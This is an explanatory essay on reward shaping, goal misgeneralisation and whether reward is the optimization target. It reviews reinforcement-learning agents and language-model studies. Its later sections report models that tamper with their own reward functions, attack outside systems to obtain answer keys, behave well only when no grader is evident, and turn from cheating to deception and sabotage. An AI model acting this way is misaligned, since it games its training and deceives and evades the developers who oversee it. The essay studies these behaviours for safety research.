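Suppose the designer instead gives a reward of 5 at the milestone, a twentieth of the reward for the goal. Under the designer's reward function, going round the cycle now earns about 1.03 per step, while staying at the milestone earns 5 per step. The best policy under that function is to stay at the milestone forever, which loses 1 per step under the true reward.

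The extended version of *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) finds the same pattern in an earlier experiment on Montezuma's Revenge, where the agent trained on a reward function learned from data. That function rewarded the agent for being at the top of a ladder on the way to a key. The agent climbed to the top rung and stayed there.

These agents go wrong during training, so a designer watching them may notice. Goal misgeneralisation is harder to catch because the agent can perform perfectly in training.

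### Goals that outlast their rewards

*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) gives some reason to doubt that fading out the shaping rewards makes an agent pursue only the final goal. Brown and Young trained agents in small mazes to reach an object of a given color and shape, such as a red cross. Reaching it gave a reward of 1 and every other step gave −0.1, with no reward for milestones. Of the 108 agents in their main analysis, 96 then trained for a second stage with a new target.

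After training, each agent faced mazes with two objects, covering all 276 pairs of 24 objects. Brown and Young fitted a single score to each object for each agent. These scores correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often in 89.73% of pairs held back from the fitting, even though nothing in training had required consistent choices between two objects.

The agents' preferences also kept traces of their history:

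- Agents went on valuing features of the first target after the second stage, even when the second target didn't share them.
- If both targets shared a feature, the agent valued it more strongly and learned less about what was new in the second target.
- Swapping the order of the two stages could change the final preferences considerably.

Shape usually mattered more than color, whereas Langosco and colleagues' agent preferred the object with the familiar color. It is evidently hard to guess which feature an agent will prefer, but Brown and Young built a simple model that predicts preferences from the training history with good accuracy, at least in these mazes.

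An agent whose milestone rewards fade out has a similar history, since it learns to pursue milestones first and the final goal later. But in the second stage of the maze experiment, the first target was gone, so a preference for it didn't reduce the agent's reward and training was unlikely to remove it. In a game, the milestones remain after their rewards are gone, so a detour to an optional one wastes time, and training can gradually discourage it. Training doesn't discourage the agent in this way from pursuing milestones it has to reach anyway.

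### Does the agent pursue reward itself?

An agent might also pursue the reward itself, rather than something in the game such as a key or the end of a level. Alex Turner, who writes as TurnTrout, argued against this in his 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*.

Turner argues that reward strengthens the computations that led to it during training, which doesn't imply that the trained network represents reward or values it. He calls an agent a *reward optimizer* if it reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task to completing the task without reward. In a note added in 2023, he limits the essay to model-free policy-gradient methods such as PPO, which don't plan with a model of the environment.

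According to *When is reward ever the optimization target*, the pseudonymous writer gwern replied that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement-learning algorithms. This reply is strongest for agents that plan. An agent that simulates the result of each action and picks the one with the highest predicted reward is pursuing predicted reward. Better planning doesn't necessarily make such an agent safer. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) points out that if an agent's reward predictions are biased, a more accurate model of the world makes it better at pursuing the wrong goal.

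Suppose a Pokémon Red agent learns from event rewards, and after training the designer changes the rule so that events give nothing and pressing Start gives 10. On Turner's account, a PPO agent whose training has ended would keep fighting trainers and walking through caves. This is surely right for the agent of Pleines and colleagues, which doesn't observe its rewards and so can't notice the change. A planning agent with an updated reward model would stop and press Start. If the designer resumed training, the PPO agent would also learn to press Start after trying it a few times. This is the ordinary effect of reinforcement and doesn't show that the agent wanted reward all along.

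Neither account predicts that the agent will try to become Champion. One expects the agent with the original rewards to pursue the game events that came before reward, and the other expects it to pursue predicted reward, which comes from the same events. Their predictions differ only when an event happens without its reward or the reward comes without the event.

The Bulbasaur agent's endless healing doesn't settle the dispute either, because an agent can hack its reward this way from habit, without any concept of reward. Turner calls this kind of reward hacking *specification gaming*.

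### Language models that know about reward

Turner has since withdrawn one of his arguments. He had reasoned that an agent can't come to value reward early in training, because it hasn't yet learned what reward is. But a language model learns about reward from text before reinforcement learning begins, so training could strengthen a tendency to seek it. He now thinks reward optimizers are more likely than he did in 2022, though he still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning won't produce one spontaneously. As evidence, he cites an Anthropic study in which a model modified its own reward function in only 8 of 33,000 trials, even though training had nudged it toward doing so.

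More recent evidence is less reassuring. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's behavior depends on what it believes its grader rewards. They trained one copy of a model on invented documents in which the grader prefers one style of code and the developer prefers another. They trained a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped. If the first copy uses its grader's preferred style 70% of the time and the second copy uses that same style 30% of the time, the gap in the grader's favor is 40 points.

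They applied this to successive versions of an OpenAI model from a reinforcement-learning run without safety training. The gap in the grader's favor tended to grow during training, while gaps between other authorities stayed close to zero. As a check, they measured a model that other researchers had trained to exploit its rewards. Its gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

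This is evidence that reinforcement learning can make a model more responsive to the source of its rewards. It doesn't quite show what Turner denied, because a model might please the grader for some further reason, and his prediction requires that the model also try to interfere with the reward signal.

In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) deliberately trained a large Anthropic model on 80 sets of tasks that it could cheat on. In simulated tests, the model would tamper with its own reward function and attack outside computer systems to get an answer key. When there was no clear grader to satisfy, it appeared to behave well.

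### From cheating to other misconduct

In an Anthropic study from November 2025, a language model that learned to cheat during training also became more inclined to deception and sabotage. According to The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie*, the researchers gave the model hints about how to manipulate its rewards and then trained it on real programming tasks. Strict instructions not to cheat made the deception and sabotage worse. One possible reason is that a model that cheats despite such instructions is also being rewarded for disobedience.

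This result does not transfer directly to shaped rewards in games. A Pokémon Red agent trained from scratch can only press seven buttons and has never read about cheating. When it learns to collect healing rewards, it has no idea that anyone would object, and no general concept of misconduct that training could strengthen. The language model probably had both. The rewards also differ, because the programming model cheated on the test of whether it had done the task, whereas a milestone reward is given explicitly for a step along the way.

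The result is more relevant to language models that train on milestones, like the household and shopping agents that learned with BEACON. A model that triggered a milestone without doing the work would be cheating in much the same sense as the programming model. Rewarding milestones reached honestly might also make cheating less likely, since the model could earn something even when the full task is too hard for it. None of these studies compared milestone rewards with a single reward at the end, so they don't show which effect would be larger.
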